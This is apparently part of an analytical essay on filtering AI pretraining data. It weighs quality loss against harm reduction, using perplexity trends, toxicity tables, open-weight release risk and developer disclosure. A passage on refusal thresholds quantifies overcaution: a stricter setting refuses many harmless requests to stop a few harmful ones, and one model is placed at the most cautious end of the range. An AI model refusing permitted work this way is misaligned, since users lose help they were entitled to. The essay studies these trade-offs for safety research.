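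OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training. Since then, pretraining has been improving again.

Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* falls between the two positions. He compared open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of general capability still rose over time at 52% of the rate of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was about the same whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. If this estimate is right, a large part of recent progress did not depend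 on lower perplexity, but a large part probably did.

This dispute is about how to pace AI development, and its implications for filters have to be inferred. If Pachocki is right, a filter that raises the loss on ordinary text sets the developer back, and the trend in loss shows by how much. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports a calculation that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A filter that raised this loss by 0.01 would have cancelled more than five months of progress at the earlier rate, but about three weeks at the later one.

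That conversion is limited because, as Cotra and Denain explain, OpenAI measured the loss on a held-out set of its own code. A filter that removed insults or virology papers could considerably weaken a model's command of everyday speech or medicine while barely changing its loss on code. Even a developer who accepts perplexity as the best general measure should therefore also measure it on text similar to what the filter removes.

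If Kaplan is right, a small rise in pretraining loss is a weaker guide to the quality of the finished product, and an unchanged loss is not enough to show that a filter did no harm. But the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes up for filtering, because an unfiltered model given the same training might still end up ahead. The right test is to give a filtered and an unfiltered model identical post-training and then compare them. *Alignment Pretraining* did this and found that filtering made little difference to benchmark scores.

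Mowshowitz also points out that perplexity is hard to compare between families of models because their tokenizers and training data differ. A team that trains both the filtered and the unfiltered model can avoid this problem, so loss is more reliable for judging a filter than for ranking different companies' models.

A model does not need to match its training data perfectly for every use. If an assistant becomes worse at predicting insults, its users probably lose nothing. But the same change makes the model worse for studying how people write online or for detecting abuse.

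### How other safeguards change the choice

A stricter filter is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the quality it costs. Other safeguards reduce the harm left for it to prevent. As a simple rule, a developer should tighten the filter if

h × n × (1 − s) > c,

where h is the harm done by one bad output, n is the number of bad outputs the stricter filter would prevent on its own, s is the share of these that other safeguards would have stopped anyway, and c is the value of the lost quality, in the same units as h. The hard part is putting values on h and c, which no experiment on a language model can supply. But experiments can show how large s is.

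Welbl and colleagues tested each of their training filters with and without the output filter. The table shows the effect of each tightening of the training filter, with toxic output again measured after toxic openings.

| Change in threshold | Change in loss on least toxic text | Toxic output, no output filter | Toxic output, with output filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter to 0.2 | +0.03 | 0.87 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.16 |
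| 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.16 → 0.13 |
| 0.1 to 0.05 | +0.15 | 0.56 → 0.41 | 0.13 → 0.08 |

The last step lowered the chance of toxic output by 0.15 without the output filter and by 0.05 with it, so the filter already provided about two thirds of the step's benefit. The step did the same damage to the model with or without the filter. After harmless openings, which are more typical of ordinary use, the step lowered the chance only from 0.02 to 0.01 when the filter was on.

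With the output filter, the last step removed fewer toxic texts than it did without the filter, even though it removed a larger percentage of the remaining toxic output (38% compared with 27%). Users are affected by the number of toxic texts they see, so a developer who reports only percentage reductions could keep tightening a filter long after it has stopped making much difference.

### Three uses, three thresholds

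Welbl and colleagues warn that safety criteria depend on the application and the audience, and that the methods that worked best in their study may not work best in other settings. The evidence on filtering suggests different choices for a public assistant, a moderation tool and an open-weight release.

The developer of a public assistant can control access, filter outputs and correct mistakes after release. For toxicity, lightly filtering the training data and also filtering outputs gives most of the benefit with little loss of quality. Strict filtering of the training data is harder to justify, especially if it makes the assistant worse at understanding some groups of users.

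Refusals need the same kind of weighing, which depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and a stricter setting refuses 5 more of every 100 harmful requests but also 1 more of every 100 harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it prevents 50 harmful answers but refuses 9,990 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least about 200 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. That may well be true of help with a biological weapon, but is unlikely to be true of a rude joke.

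A moderation tool has to recognise abuse, and it usually returns a label instead of writing text. Its tendency to write insults therefore hardly matters, but being bad at predicting them is a defect. Toxicity filters made models worse at recognising abuse in both DeepMind's experiment and that of Longpre and colleagues, so the best choice may be no toxicity filter at all. Welbl and colleagues add that a filtered model may also be worse at spotting toxicity in its own output, an ability that some methods rely on to make a model correct itself. Filtering would then weaken those methods, and the simple rule above would overestimate its benefit.

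A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't force anyone to use an output filter and can't recall the model. For dangerous knowledge, s is therefore close to zero against a determined user, and the possible harm is large. This justifies a stricter filter and a greater loss of quality in neighbouring subjects. The case for a strict toxicity filter is weaker, because a user can easily retrain a model to write insults.

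The benefit of filtering also depends on what other models can already do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. If people can already download an equally capable model with the same dangerous knowledge, filtering a new one prevents little harm. But the report warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one. Developers have the strongest reason to filter when their model would be the most capable one available for download.

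### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Reflection have described filtering in the models they released for download. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that versions of its gpt-oss models retrained for harmful purposes did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability. This is evidence about the benefit of the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit came from the filter, or how much the filter reduced the models' performance on harmless biology.

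The *Beam Model Technical Report* measures how often Reflection's 501-billion-parameter Beam refuses harmful requests and how often it complies with harmless ones. Reflection says these two figures, mentioned earlier, place Beam on the Pareto frontier of open-weight models, at the point with the highest refusal rate for harmful requests. By definition, any other model on that frontier must comply with more harmless requests, so Reflection chose the most cautious end of the range.

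Publishing both figures lets users judge the trade-off. But the figures describe the finished model, after filtering, safety training and merging, so they can't be used to work out how much the filter alone reduced quality. Measuring that requires training a second model without the filter, which is expensive at this scale. The most detailed figures on lost quality still come from research models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's pairs.

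Bengio and colleagues find that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that policymakers have limited information about how well these work. A developer could make its filter much easier to assess by publishing how much of the text it removed, whether it replaced that text, and how performance changed on the closest harmless subjects. This would not reveal the dangerous material itself, although a precise description of the filter might help someone work out what is missing.

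### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of evidence for governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, concludes that filtering training data is effective against some undesired capabilities and shows promise for making models more reliably safe. It lists three obstacles: the high cost of filtering very large datasets, errors in deciding what to remove, and damage to the dataset's quality. The report makes no policy recommendations.

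The first obstacle need not be serious, depending on the method. The two-step filter in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, takes little compute. Errors are probably the bigger obstacle. Bengio and colleagues note that they are harder to avoid because web text comes in many languages, moderation reflects cultural biases, and whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Nearly all the filtering experiments on toxicity and weapons knowledge used English text, so they provide little evidence about how much quality speakers of other languages would lose.

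According to the report, filtering seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. The contrast between weapons knowledge and toxicity fits this pattern, as do the results of *Alignment Pretraining*. Developers should therefore expect to gain more from filtering out a specialised subject than from filtering out an undesirable behaviour.

For open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues state that removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later, though it may also affect beneficial capabilities. The factor of ten describes how much harder a model is to retrain, so the risk isn't necessarily ten times lower. A well-equipped attacker may have ten times as much data and computing power to spare, while the extra effort may deter a casual user.

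According to the report, no single safeguard is reliable enough, and preventing some harms may require several layers of protection, known as defence in depth. The report describes filters on inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computation and that some attacks get past them. A developer who can rely on several layers can make the training filter mild enough to spare most ordinary text, though this no longer works once the model is available for download.
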